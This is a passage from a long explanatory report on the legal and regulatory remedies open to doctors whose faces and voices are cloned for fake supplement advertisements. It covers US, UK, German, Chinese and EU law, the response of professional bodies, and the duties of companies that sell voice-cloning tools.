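The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main American law on deceptive advertising, section 5 of the FTC Act. The agency must show that an advertisement would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, but it does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone or that the surgeon is famous. Claiming that the capsules regrow cartilage is also deceptive if the seller has no sound scientific evidence for it.

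Protzmann (2026), in *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law*, argues that advertisers are responsible for what a digital replica says about their product, and that labelling the video as AI cannot cure an endorsement the person never gave. Protzmann is a lawyer at the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator. Companies cooperate with the division voluntarily, so it has more influence over established brands than over a supplement seller hiding behind a shell company.

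The FTC can get an injunction against a deceptive advertiser fairly easily, but refunds are harder to get. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not recover money through its usual route to federal court. Unless the seller broke a specific rule, the FTC generally has to win an administrative case and then show in court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. If the seller broke a rule, the FTC can go straight to court for refunds and can also seek civil penalties, which in 2025 were up to $53,088 for each knowing violation. PolicyRisk's *Digital Firm Settles FTC Unfair Practices Claims* (2026) reports that the FTC left that figure unchanged for 2026.

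The FTC may be able to get refunds without a rule about endorsements. A separate federal law forbids online sellers to make recurring charges without clear disclosure and consent, and allows the same refunds and penalties. An American seller would break that law by setting up a hidden monthly debit, as the sellers of Glyco Balance did to Janis in Adelaide. A 2024 FTC rule also bans fake testimonials from well-known people who supposedly used a product. That rule could cover a television doctor who seems to take the capsules herself, but probably not a local surgeon who only recommends them.

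### What does the impersonation rule cover?

The FTC's impersonation rule, which took effect on April 1, 2024, forbids posing as a government body, a business or an officer of either if this is likely to affect people's choices about goods or services. The FTC explains that the rule also forbids misrepresenting "affiliation with, including endorsement or sponsorship by" any of them.

The FTC's *Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* has no section on individuals, but it defines a business to include non-profit organisations and an "officer" to include any employee or agent. Read literally, the rule therefore covers a fake endorsement attributed to a surgeon who works for a hospital or runs her own practice. The section on government would cover one attributed to a government scientist.

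The seller could answer that the advertisement exploited the surgeon's personal reputation and implied nothing about her hospital. That answer would be weak if the video showed the hospital's logo or gave her job title. A retired doctor with no employer or practice seems to have no protection under the rule. No court appears to have decided how the rule applies to a cloned professional, so anyone who complains to the FTC should name her employer and point out every reference to it in the advertisement.

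The FTC has mostly used the rule against other kinds of fraud. The FTC (2026) reports that by June 2026 it had brought a dozen actions and obtained more than $70 million for consumers. The six cases it names involve schemes such as impersonating the tax authorities or a health insurer, and none involves a cloned professional. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025. Some of the costliest began with a fake bank security alert. The agency has to divide its attention between these scams and supplement scams that take $300 from each buyer.

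### Has the FTC extended the rule to individuals?

The FTC proposed two additions to the rule in early 2024. The first would have banned the impersonation of individuals, with the FTC citing AI deepfakes as one reason. The second would have made companies liable for supplying goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, someone would use for illegal impersonation. Legal Dive noted that the second proposal could affect AI companies and payment platforms.

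The FTC announced in the Federal Register (2024) that it would not proceed "at this time" with the clause on suppliers. Technology groups had objected that the clause would force companies to police the misuse of their products and would discourage useful tools. The consumer group Truth in Advertising supported the clause.

The proposed ban on impersonating individuals remains pending. Even some opponents of the supplier clause supported it, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The FTC held a hearing on the ban on January 17, 2025, three days before a new administration took office. Truth in Advertising, which spoke at the hearing, lists no later step in its timeline, *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*. Counsel Stack's *Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* still lists only three sections in the rule, covering definitions, government impersonation and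 business impersonation. The FTC does not appear to have formally withdrawn the proposal.

Adopting the proposed rule against impersonating individuals would let the FTC seek refunds and penalties directly over a fake endorsement attributed to any doctor, without arguing about whether she was an "officer" of a business. It would not make any new conduct illegal, because section 5 of the FTC Act already prohibits deceptive impersonation of individuals.

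In September 2026 the FTC began considering whether to update the rule, or act in some other way, against *ad optimisation* that spreads impersonation scams, according to *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026). Ad optimisation is the automatic selection of viewers and ad versions to get the best response. The FTC's notice, quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026), said that platforms profit from this "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate". The FTC has not proposed specific wording, and comments closed on November 30. The original rule took more than two years from first notice to taking effect, so a new one is unlikely to help the surgeon soon.

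### When the product itself is illegal

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can act against the capsules even if the endorsement is genuine. American law treats a product as a drug, whatever it contains, if its seller intends it to treat, cure or prevent a disease. A supplement company may say its capsules support healthy joints, but if it says they cure arthritis, it is selling a drug and needs FDA approval first. The cream Beth Holland bought for her lipedema would probably count as a drug for the same reason.

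The clone's words can help the FDA prove what the seller intended, but only if the agency can connect the seller to the advertisement. A careful company might print "supports joint health" on the bottle and leave the promise of a cure to an affiliate's video. Laboratory tests can support a separate case. The capsules Janis received contained about a quarter of the advertised dose, and in the United States a false statement of ingredients on a label is illegal in itself.

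The FDA usually begins with a warning letter, which imposes no penalty but asks the company to explain within 15 working days how it will correct the problem. If the company ignores it, the FDA can ask the Justice Department to seek an injunction, have the stock seized, or file criminal charges. The FDA can also stop shipments at the border, even when nobody knows who owns the online shop. But it does not approve supplements before they go on sale, so it often learns about a product only after people have taken it.

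For investment scams, the Securities and Exchange Commission has similar powers to freeze assets and return money to investors.

### British regulators

CMS's *Deepfake ‘doctors’* (2026), a law firm's note on the fakes of David Taylor-Robinson, warns that such videos raise consumer protection and advertising problems as well as claims for the person copied. Britain divides the work among several bodies:

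| Body | When it can act | What it can do to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising Standards Authority | The advertisement is misleading or the endorsement is not genuine | Publish a ruling and ask platforms to remove the advertisement, but not impose a fine |
| Competition and Markets Authority | The seller treats consumers unfairly, for example by inventing a cure | Fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover and order compensation |
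| Local Trading Standards services | The advertisement is misleading or makes an illegal health claim for a food | Investigate and prosecute |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | The seller presents an unlicensed product as a treatment for disease | Seize stock and prosecute, with up to two years in prison |
| Financial Conduct Authority | Someone promotes an investment without authorisation | Publish a warning, seek court orders and prosecute |

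The Competition and Markets Authority gained the power to impose fines without going to court only in April 2025. It can also order compensation, which makes it the most useful of these bodies for buyers, but it normally takes on problems that affect a whole market rather than one seller's capsules.

A British doctor, like a Polish one, might not have to prove that the video is fake. Britain has the same ban on health claims for food that cite an individual doctor, and it also prohibits advertisements to the public for medicines from referring to a health professional's recommendation.

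British regulators face the same difficulty as a doctor who sues a foreign seller. Taylor-Robinson's clone, for example, recommended a probiotic from Wellness Nest, an American company. A fine is hard to collect from a company with no money in Britain, so regulators often have to ask a platform to remove the advertisement or a foreign authority to act.

### The seller who blames an affiliate

A seller who recruits affiliates usually works through a network, which gives each affiliate a link containing a code. When a buyer orders through the link, software credits the sale to that code. Suppose the capsules in the surgeon's fake endorsement cost $300 and the commission is 40%. The affiliate who cloned her earns $120 from each order, and the seller keeps $180 before its other costs.

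The seller may know the affiliate only by an account number. It may never see the video, particularly if the affiliate shows it only to selected Facebook users, and its contract with the affiliate probably forbids fake endorsements. Wellness Nest could therefore be telling the truth when it denies any link to the accounts that used Taylor-Robinson's clone.

American courts do not always excuse a company because its affiliates wrote the deceptive ads. In FTC v. LeadClick Media (2016), marketers in LeadClick's affiliate network had promoted weight-loss products on fake news sites. A federal appeals court in New York held LeadClick liable, although it had not written the sites, because it knew about the deception, took part in it and had the authority to control it. The court also rejected LeadClick's Section 230 defence. LeadClick had to give up $11.9 million, but since AMG Capital Management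 v. FTC (2021) the FTC could no longer obtain that money in the same way.

A professional can make it harder for the seller to claim ignorance by writing to it as soon as she finds the fake. She should include the link, the affiliate's code and a clear statement that she never endorsed the product. If the seller keeps paying commission on that code, the FTC has evidence that the seller knew about the fake.

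### The Cologne ruling

German law is stricter and forbids advertising medicines to the public with recommendations from health professionals, scientists or celebrities. Trade and consumer associations can sue companies that break such rules, so a doctor can pass her evidence to one of them instead of suing or waiting for a public regulator.

On September 11, 2025, the Cologne appeal court ruled on an 18-second video in which an influencer promoted an over-the-counter medicine. A trade association had sued the pharmaceutical company but not the influencer. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the company lost on two grounds: the compulsory side-effect warning appeared only in the caption, and the influencer, who had more than 100,000 followers, counted as a celebrity. The court also held that an influencer in a paid partnership is the advertiser's agent, which made the company responsible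 for the post.

Reed Smith points out that responsibility for agents extends to misleading advertising of any product, so the ruling could matter to a supplement seller. If the seller hired a marketing agency that cloned a doctor, the seller could not avoid an injunction by saying it had never asked for a clone.

A seller who only pays commission to an independent affiliate has a better defence. In 2023 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to hold Amazon responsible for an affiliate's misleading website about mattresses, because the affiliate ran the site as its own business and was not Amazon's agent. Someone who makes a fake video of Eckart von Hirschhausen to advertise whichever diet product pays best looks more like that affiliate than like the influencer in Cologne. An association would have a stronger case if it could show that the seller supplied the video, approved it or directed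 the campaign. Without proof of at least a commission agreement, the Cologne reasoning does not apply, however much the seller earned from the fake.

### What can investigators trace?

Investigators can often learn more from one purchase than from the video. They order the capsules with a card they can monitor, keep the packaging and record every page between the advertisement and the checkout. They can then follow three sets of records:

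- **The web address.** A privacy service may hide the owner from the public, but the company that registered the address has payment details and login records. If one card paid for several shops, the same person may run them all.
- **The payment.** The card statement names a payee. The bank that processes its card payments should know who owns that business and where the money goes next.
- **The delivery.** The parcel may show a warehouse or a return address. The warehouse knows who pays for storage, and customs forms can name the importer.

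Unlike the surgeon, the FTC can demand such records before it files a case. It can also ask a court to freeze a seller's accounts without warning the seller first.

Sellers hide from regulators by opening payment accounts through shell companies with *straw owners*, people who lend their names but do not control the business. The FTC alleged that Apex Capital Group, which sold supplements and skin products through supposedly free trials, used dozens of such companies. Transact Pro, a Latvian payment company that had handled some of the sales, settled with the FTC for $3.5 million. Payment companies are easier to find than supplement sellers and have more to lose, but the FTC has to show that they did more than process ordinary transactions.

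### Which sellers have paid?

The closest American precedents predate deepfakes. In 2017 the FTC settled with Tarr Inc. and its owners, who had sold more than 40 products using fake news sites and invented celebrity endorsements. The judgment was for $179 million, but the FTC agreed to suspend it once they paid $6.4 million, less than 4% of the total. The FTC often does this when defendants cannot pay more, so even a successful case may return only a small part of what buyers lost.

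More recent settlements concern impersonated companies. Doxo, an online bill payment service, and two of its founders agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle claims that they misled customers about fees and ran ads impersonating billers, according to Law360's *Doxo To Pay FTC $2.1M Over Misleading Ads And Fees*.

In 2025 Beijing's market regulator fined a company that had used an AI clone of Li Zimeng, a state television presenter, to sell fish oil. The regulator could reach the company because it was local. The sellers behind the fakes of Jonathan Shaw, David Amron and Divya Perumal are not known to have faced any penalty.

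Some investigations may not be public yet, since regulators rarely announce them before they sue. A larger reason for the shortage of cases is probably that sellers are hard to find. A regulator may also stop a product over its health claims or hidden charges without mentioning whose face appeared in the advertisement.

### What buyers can recover

Buyers often have a better chance with their card company, as Holland did, than with a regulator. An American who pays by credit card can formally dispute a charge within 60 days of the statement if the goods never arrive or are not what the seller agreed to deliver. If the right product arrives but does not work, the buyer may have to rely on a *chargeback*, in which the bank reverses a payment under the card network's own rules. British credit card companies share the seller's liability for misrepresentation when an item costs more than £100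 but no more than £30,000.

People who pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency have weaker protection. A buyer should also cancel any permission for future charges, since a refund may not stop the next monthly debit.

Refunds won by the FTC go to buyers and civil penalties go to the Treasury, so the surgeon gets none of this money. But chargebacks can hurt the seller, which loses the payment and usually owes its bank a fee. A business with too many disputed sales can also lose the ability to accept cards. Losing card payments may end a campaign faster than an investigation would, unless the seller has another shell company ready.

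Disputes also create dated evidence that people bought the capsules because they believed the surgeon had recommended them. She would need this evidence for a false endorsement claim. Her receptionist can ask patients who call about the capsules to keep the parcel, save the advertisement and contact their bank before the time limit for disputes expires.

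## What have professional bodies done?

The Los Angeles surgeon has so far had to find the fake, report it and look for a lawyer largely by herself. A medical association, licensing board or hospital could do some of this work, but those that have responded to deepfakes have mostly issued warnings or lobbied for new laws. No professional body is known to have won money for an impersonated member, and an employer obtained the best-documented removal.

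### The American Medical Association's seven principles

On April 29, 2026, the American Medical Association, the largest organisation of American doctors, published a policy framework on deepfakes. Narang (2026) reports in *American Medical Association Shares Framework to Address the Escalating Risk* that the framework is only a set of guidelines for now, but the association wants legislators to turn it into legal duties.

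The seven principles in the American Medical Association's *AI-Generated Deepfakes* combine existing law, proposals for legislation, and promises that hospitals and technology vendors could make in contracts today:

| Principle | Already American law? | What needs legislation | What a contract could do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor's identity is a protected right | Mostly, under state rights of publicity | A single national right | State that a hospital gains no right to license a doctor's likeness by employing her |
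| No deceptive impersonation | Yes, for false endorsements in advertising | A rule that a missing AI label counts towards a finding of deception | Little, since scammers sign no contracts with doctors |
| Opt-in, revocable consent | Partly, since most states require consent for advertising | A duty on health advertisers to check that the doctor agreed | Nearly all of it, for hospitals and vendors |
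| Labels and watermarks | In a few states, mainly for invented people | A general duty to label | Require labels on a hospital's own AI videos |
| Shared responsibility | Partly, since California bars AI systems from implying that they hold a health care licence | Fast takedown of health deepfakes by platforms | Commit vendors to safeguards |
| Enforcement | Partly, through the FTC | A designated agency with explicit powers | Require vendors to keep records and answer doctors by a deadline |
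| No monitoring burden on doctors | No | A duty on platforms to look for fakes | Make the hospital responsible for monitoring |

The first principle matters most to a surgeon whose hospital owns the footage of her lectures. Without a clause protecting her likeness, the footage could end up in one of the "deceptively-authorized" deepfakes Rothman describes.

The ban on impersonation covers content that falsely conveys a doctor's endorsement, authorship or medical judgment and is likely to mislead a reasonable patient about a health decision. It applies to "materially altered" as well as AI-generated content, so it fits David Amron's re-edited footage better than the NO FAKES Act does.

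Consent would have to be separate from an employment agreement or a general media release. It would specify whether the hospital may use the doctor's image, voice or avatar, for what purpose, for how long, and who will see the result. The doctor could withdraw it if the risks or her role changed. A surgeon could ask for these terms the next time her clinic wants to film her. They would protect her better than the NO FAKES Act, which might let the clinic keep using a licensed replica after she left.

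Labels will do little against scammers, who have no reason to use them. They are more useful for honest videos, and the association accepts that deepfakes can benefit medical education and training.

The association wants a federal agency that can investigate, demand records, seek injunctions and penalties, and order corrective notices. The agency would also publish an annual report on impersonations and how well platforms remove them, providing figures that nobody has now. But the framework proposes no minimum award for the doctor and no rule on her legal fees, so it would not make an ordinary lawsuit more affordable.

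The association's last principle, that doctors should not have to monitor the internet or enforce their own rights, is the hardest to achieve. Under the NO FAKES Act, which the association supports, the surgeon would still have to find each fake and send a valid notice before most of the platform's duties began.

### Has the framework changed anything?

No law or federal rule is known to have adopted the framework. The association's main effort since April has been supporting the NO FAKES Act. After the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in June, John Whyte, the association's chief executive, urged Congress to pass it quickly. Henry reports in *AMA backs bill aimed at combating AI-generated deepfakes* that nearly 40 other organisations had endorsed the revised version, including groups for songwriters, actors and authors. The doctors joined a campaign the entertainment industry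 had already built, so it is hard to tell whether they changed any votes. The bill has been stalled since Ted Cruz objected on the Senate floor in September.

The American Medical Association's *National Advocacy Update* (2026) reported in August that the association had been thanked at a Senate Aging Committee hearing for its work against AI fraud. The association had also supported a bill on chatbots used by older Americans, but that bill would not help a doctor whose face appears in a supplement advertisement.

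Doctors still lack practical advice. Axios reported that in May the association was itself seeking guidance on how an impersonated doctor should respond and whether malpractice or cyber insurance could help. In September, *AI is impersonating doctors* (Shryock, 2026) reported that medical organisations' advocacy was still catching up with the technology and that many doctors did not know what to do.

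### The California bill that doctors wrote for themselves

Loma Linda University (2026) noted in a policy brief that few laws deal specifically with health advertising. The California Medical Association therefore sponsored SB 1146, which would have required advertisers to disclose when a health professional promoting a health product was AI-generated or substantially altered with AI. Disclosing a clone would not have made it legal, because the bill did not authorise anyone to use a doctor's likeness without consent.

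The Medical Board of California, the state's licensing board, supported SB 1146 and knew of no opposition, according to its *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The Senate had passed the bill by 36 votes to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1146* (2026). The bill apparently did not pass the whole legislature, since it is not one of the two bills on synthetic or digital characters that Tobey, Carr and Atleson list as passed that session in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026).

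Californian doctors had more success with AB 489, the law against AI systems that pose as licensed clinicians. The California Medical Association supported it, according to a law firm's note, Hooper Lundy's *California's AB 489 Signed into Law*. SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, backed SB 1050, which the governor signed in September 2026, as Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'* reports. SB 1050 requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers who are not recognisable as any real person and, unlike New York's similar law, also covers audio-only advertisements. These two laws are the clearest evidence that professional bodies can change the rules, but neither entitles a cloned surgeon to damages.

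In 2025 the Australian Medical Association wrote to the communications minister proposing a portal for reporting fakes, a deadline for platforms to remove them, and fines for those that didn't comply. It also wanted anyone promoting a medical product to prove their identity. According to The Medical Republic, it repeated these demands to the prime minister in 2026 and added that sellers should have to publish a way to contact them. Scammers have impersonated its president, Danielle McMullen, and a former president, Kerryn Phelps, whose case appears in Hospital + Healthcare's *Deepfakes mimicking health professionals pose real risk*. Norman Swan said that after almost two years of fakes, press coverage and talks with Meta, effectively nothing had changed.

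### Warnings from hospitals

In August 2026 UZ Gent, a Belgian university hospital, warned the public about fake videos of its doctors, including Piet Hoebeke. UZ Leuven, another university hospital, had issued a similar warning earlier that year, and the Belgian doctors' association BVAS had done so in April, according to CaraComp's *That Doctor Selling You a Miracle Pill Online?* (2026). CaraComp sells face-comparison software, so it has an interest in publicising the problem.

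Nobody seems to have measured whether such warnings prevent purchases. People who see an advertisement on Facebook may never visit the hospital's website. A warning still helps patients who doubt the advertisement and search for the doctor's name, and it gives receptionists something to send to callers.

Radboudumc, a Dutch university hospital, went further in January 2026 by asking the public to report suspicious videos of its staff through a form. *Increase in deepfakes also affects healthcare providers* (Radboudumc, 2026) admits that the hospital cannot intercept every fake. The form could help with dark ads, which the doctor may never see. It should ask for a screenshot, the account's name and any link, because Divya Perumal could not report the fake of her to Meta without a web address.

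### Help with removal

The Baker Heart and Diabetes Institute's intellectual property complaint is still the best evidence that an institution changed an outcome. Jonathan Shaw told InSight+ that the complaint got the fake version of him removed within hours, and Swan also attributes the removal to the legal threat.

The institute acted as Shaw's employer, not as his professional body. A specialist college could do the same if it owned the source footage, and colleges often film the conference talks that scammers tend to copy. SmarterArticles reports that Perumal notified her specialist college and Ophthalmology New Zealand. Neither is known to have got the fake removed.

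A professional body that owns no footage can still help by keeping a current list of platform contacts, preparing standard notices, and confirming a member's identity when a platform asks. It can also notice when the same seller has copied several members, which those members might not discover on their own.

### Who pays for a lawsuit?

No medical association or medical defence organisation is known to have paid for a doctor to sue over a deepfake advertisement. In AusDoc's *Can doctors do anything about the deepfake medical misinformation threat?*, Australian law professor Jeannie Paterson says impersonated doctors have some legal options but can find them complicated and frustrating.

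An association would get the most from its money by funding a test case. Renate Künast, with HateAid's support, established a stay-down duty in Frankfurt that other people, including Eckart von Hirschhausen, could then use. In the United States, a medical association could fund a case on whether Section 230 protects platforms from right-of-publicity claims. The answer would matter to every doctor in the country, but a single surgeon is unlikely to spend several years and a large sum on the question when her own damages might be $750.

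### Can a public register expose a fake?

Medical regulators publish registers that let patients check whether someone is a licensed doctor. These help against an invented doctor whose name isn't listed, but they don't show which products a real doctor recommends. They can also make a clone more convincing by confirming the real doctor's credentials. Shaw's genuine credentials made his clone more convincing to Janis, the buyer in Adelaide.

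Regulators in other professions also publish warnings about impostors. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority lists "clone firms", scams that use the names of authorised businesses, and tells readers how to reach the genuine firm. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, publishes alerts about emails and websites that misuse the names of real lawyers. With a doctor's permission, a medical regulator could add a warning to the doctor's entry that fake advertisements are using their likeness. That warning might have stopped Janis because it would have appeared where she was already looking.

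### Finance, law, broadcasting and academia

Financial regulators have dealt with impostors for longer than medical bodies have. In 2020 FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, warned firms that fraudsters were building websites in the names of real brokers. The notice predates the current wave of deepfakes and is more useful for reporting a copied website than a cloned video. John Suddeth and the other impersonated investment professionals sued Meta themselves.

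The American Bar Association endorsed the NO FAKES Act. Broadcasters' associations from all 50 states also wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill, according to TV Tech's *Broadcasters Back NO FAKES Act*. Their members have reason to care because scammers copy presenters and imitate the format of news interviews.

Most of the known help for academics has come from outside their professional bodies. For example, a charity put David Taylor-Robinson in touch with Full Fact. A learned society could also introduce its members to fact-checkers, at almost no cost.

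### Whom should an impersonated doctor tell?

A doctor should tell her employer first, because the hospital may own the footage, have a lawyer, and already be receiving calls from patients. She should also send the hospital a copy of the fake, the date she found it, and a short statement that she took no part in making it.

No general rule appears to require a doctor to report a deepfake of herself to her regulator, but a letter like those the Baker Institute sent is a sensible precaution if the fake gives dangerous advice or claims official approval. A dated letter helps show that the doctor objected before anyone complained about her.

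She should tell her malpractice insurer about the fake promptly, particularly if a patient says it harmed them. Many policies require doctors to report circumstances that could lead to a claim, and reporting late can put the cover at risk. She should also ask whether the policy covers licensing board complaints as well as lawsuits. Malpractice cover generally pays to defend a doctor, not to sue a scammer or search for fakes. A separate cyber policy might cover some of those costs, depending on its wording.

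How a doctor tells her patients about a fake should depend on how dangerous it is. If it promotes a useless vitamin, a notice on the clinic's website may be enough. If it tells people to stop taking a prescribed drug, the clinic should contact the patients who take it. Swan suggests that practices use posters and waiting-room screens to tell patients that anything online that seems to show one of their doctors selling a product is fake, and to ask them to report what they see. No notice should link to the advertisement.

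Janice Tan, a technology adviser to the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, told The Medical Republic that doctors should not humiliate patients who believed a fake. She recommends finding out why the fake convinced them before going through the evidence. This takes longer, but patients who feel foolish may not admit they have stopped taking a medicine.

### Could a fake lead to a complaint or a lawsuit?

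A fake endorsement can look like professional misconduct. *Medical influencers navigating social media as doctors*, guidance from the MDU, a British organisation that defends doctors, sets out what the General Medical Council, Britain's medical regulator, expects of doctors who speak publicly. They must be able to justify what they write, take reasonable steps to check it, and declare conflicts of interest. A clone that praises an unproven capsule without mentioning payment appears to break all of these rules. The guidance concerns what doctors themselves publish, so it does not make them responsible for a stranger's video, but a patient who complains may not know the video is fake.

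California's rules are similar. Licensed practitioners may not spread false or misleading advertising or cause someone else to do so, and the licensing board can discipline those who do. If the surgeon neither made nor approved the advertisement, she has a complete defense, but she may still have to answer the board's questions and pay a lawyer.

Whyte's warning that patients could sue is reasonable, but no impersonated doctor is known to have had to pay a patient. A patient would normally have to show that the doctor breached a duty to them, which is difficult if she had nothing to do with the video. Her legal position is weaker if she does nothing after learning that one of her own patients has stopped taking a drug because of the fake. She should correct the advice and record the conversation in the patient's notes.

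The most useful evidence is usually the original footage. If the fake repeats a professional's movements from an old lecture but changes the words, she can show the two side by side. She should also save the advertisement before reporting it, because the platform may delete it.

### Should professional bodies be able to report and sue?

One proposal is to give professional bodies *collective standing*, the right to act for members without each member filing a separate complaint or lawsuit. The case for letting them report fakes is strong. YouTube, for example, refuses privacy complaints from an impersonated doctor's colleagues or employer. A medical association could confirm her identity from its records and report twenty versions of an advertisement while she sees patients. In the EU, associations can already notify platforms of illegal content, but their notices get priority only if they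 have trusted flagger status.

An association might also misuse this power by reporting a doctor's genuine supplement advertisement because colleagues dislike it, or a satirical video because it embarrasses the profession. Platforms could guard against both by requiring the doctor's signed authority and limiting the fast route to advertisements and product endorsements.

Lawsuits are harder. American federal courts let an association sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued, the case relates to the association's purpose, and the members do not have to take part individually. An injunction might meet that test, but damages usually would not, because each doctor has to prove her own loss. A court might also need evidence from each doctor that she had not consented. An association also cannot establish standing by pointing to the money it has spent warning people about fakes.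 In FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine (2024), the Supreme Court held that medical associations could not establish standing by spending money to oppose a policy.

Legislators could include a broader right to sue in a new statute, but they may not think of it. Although the California Medical Association sponsored SB 1146, the bill would have let only the attorney general, a district attorney or the person depicted sue. Tennessee lets record companies sue on behalf of musicians under exclusive contract. That model would suit doctors badly because the American Medical Association insists that a doctor's identity is not a transferable asset. If a doctor signed an authority to act against a particular campaign, an association could sue without acquiring any rights over the doctor's likeness.

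Doctors can also sue together under existing law. If one Californian company had cloned ten of them, they could claim at least $7,500 between them under section 3344, plus any provable profits and their legal fees. Once one doctor came forward, an association could find the other nine and pay for the first subpoenas. It would still have to identify the seller, and Section 230 would protect Facebook from its claims as much as from the surgeon's.

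## What does the law require of companies that offer voice and face cloning?

Whoever cloned the Los Angeles surgeon probably used a cloning company's software. That company may be easier to find than the capsule seller, and it may have money to pay damages. Laws now place three kinds of duty on such companies: not to supply a tool made for impersonation, to obtain or check the consent of the person being cloned, and to mark the output as artificial. These duties give her little recourse against a general-purpose service that a stranger misused. The best-known lawsuits over cloned voices accuse the companies themselves of choosing and copying the voices.

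### Tools made for impersonation

Tennessee's ELVIS Act has a separate clause for cloning tools. Under the text in the Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), the surgeon would have to prove three things:

- The company distributed the tool or otherwise made it available.
- The tool's "primary purpose or function" is to produce the photograph, voice or likeness of "a particular, identifiable individual".
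- The company knew that this person had not authorised it to make the photograph, voice or likeness available.

She could seek the same remedies as under the rest of the act. The law firms Holland & Knight (2024) and Alston & Bird say a violation is also a misdemeanour, but the clause itself mentions only civil liability. Alston & Bird gives the maximum sentence as 11 months and 29 days in jail.

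An app sold as a Norman Swan voice generator would fit this description, but a service that copies whatever voice a customer uploads would not, because its purpose isn't to copy a particular person. That would be true even if most of its customers were scammers, as long as they copied many different people.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) read the clause more broadly, as aimed at those responsible for any AI platform that lets users create audio tracks. But the wording the firm quoted lacks the phrase "particular, identifiable", which is in the enacted text and excludes most general services. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, cautions that nobody yet knows how courts will interpret "primary purpose or function".

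When a customer uploads the surgeon's lecture, the service may store a reusable copy of her voice. Her best argument is that this copy, rather than the whole service, is an "algorithm" or "tool" whose only function is to produce her speech. If she told the company she had never agreed and it left the voice available, the company would also have the necessary knowledge. No court appears to have considered this argument, and the company could reply that the clause covers products, not a customer's files.

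The NO FAKES Act would add a federal ban. The U.S. Senate text, as introduced in May 2026, covers a product or service that meets any one of these tests:

- Its makers primarily designed it to produce unauthorised digital replicas.
- It has only limited commercial value for anything else.
- The company markets it for that purpose, or knowingly works with someone who does.

All three tests concern replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals". A general cloning service could therefore fall under the ban for advertising Oprah Winfrey's voice for a sales video, but probably not for using the slogan "clone any voice".

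The surgeon could sue under this clause. A company would owe her at least $25,000 for each banned product, and an individual developer at least $5,000. The minimum would be $750,000 for an online service that had made no good-faith effort to follow the bill's rules. But the same text would protect suppliers of all other cloning tools from direct or indirect liability for replicas that customers published. The Judiciary Committee's rewrite still treats impersonation tools as a separate category.

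Tennessee's clause would survive if the bill passed, because the introduced text also preserves older state claims over cloning tools.

The bill's three tests closely follow a 1998 American ban on devices for breaking copy protection. The tests suit those devices because breaking copy protection is usually their main use. But voice cloning also lets people with motor neurone disease keep a version of their own voice, and lets film companies dub actors into other languages. A ban based on purpose protects those uses, but it also protects a company that knows about widespread abuse and does nothing. The Federal Trade Commission's shelved proposal on suppliers would have gone further, because it covered companies with reason to know about illegal impersonation.

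### Whose consent must the company obtain?

Since January 2023, China has required companies whose services edit faces or voices to prompt users to notify the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent. The company does not have to contact the person, so a scammer can ignore the prompt. Regulators can order a company to correct violations or suspend its service, and can fine it under related laws.

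In China, professionals can sue under the Civil Code, which protects a person's image and voice. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor surnamed Yin. A media company had passed her recordings to a software company, which turned them into a text-to-speech voice that other businesses then sold. The court held that owning the recordings did not give the companies the right to clone her voice, and ordered the two companies to pay 250,000 yuan. But the software company had made the clone itself rather than just offering a tool for others to use.

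Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act gives an impersonated professional a stronger claim, at least in theory. A company must get a person's written release before it collects their voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry. If it doesn't, the person can sue without proving any loss and recover $1,000 for a careless violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, plus legal fees. Since 2024, each person can recover only one award for repeated collection by the same method.

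If the act covers cloning, a company would have to find out whose voice each customer had uploaded, because it cannot get a release from someone it hasn't identified.

The company could deny that it had collected a voiceprint. Cloning software typically turns a recording into a list of numbers describing how the speaker sounds. In Zellmer v. Meta (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the act did not cover similar numbers that Meta had computed from the faces of people without Facebook accounts, because the numbers could not identify those people. The surgeon could answer that the numbers describing her voice can identify her, because they are precise enough to reproduce it.

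She would also have to show that the important events took place mainly in Illinois, which would be easier for a surgeon in Chicago than for one in Los Angeles. Texas also requires consent before companies capture biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose, but only its attorney general can sue to enforce that law.

Other recent suits concern recordings that companies allegedly used to develop AI. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) reports claims that nine companies took people's recordings without consent. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that Google and Meta have asked federal judges to dismiss similar suits by audiobook narrators and others. Wins in these suits would do little to help a surgeon whose voice a customer uploaded after the company had finished training its model.

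Under EU data protection law, anyone who clones a doctor's voice or face from a recording needs a legal basis for doing so. The cloning company may argue that it only processes the recording on behalf of its customer, who decides what to upload and why. If a court agreed, most of the responsibility would fall on the customer, in this case the scammer.

### Who must mark a deepfake?

Rules on marking AI content are part of a wider growth in measures on online information. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) counted 71 laws, proposals and policies on false or harmful online information in 2025, up from 11 in 2016. It also found that new measures since 2023 have focused more on platforms, remedies for victims and provenance (information about where content came from).

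Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets different duties for providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. It must make sure that software can detect that the system's audio, images, video and text are artificial. A *deployer* uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional activity, and must disclose that any deepfake it makes with the system is artificial.

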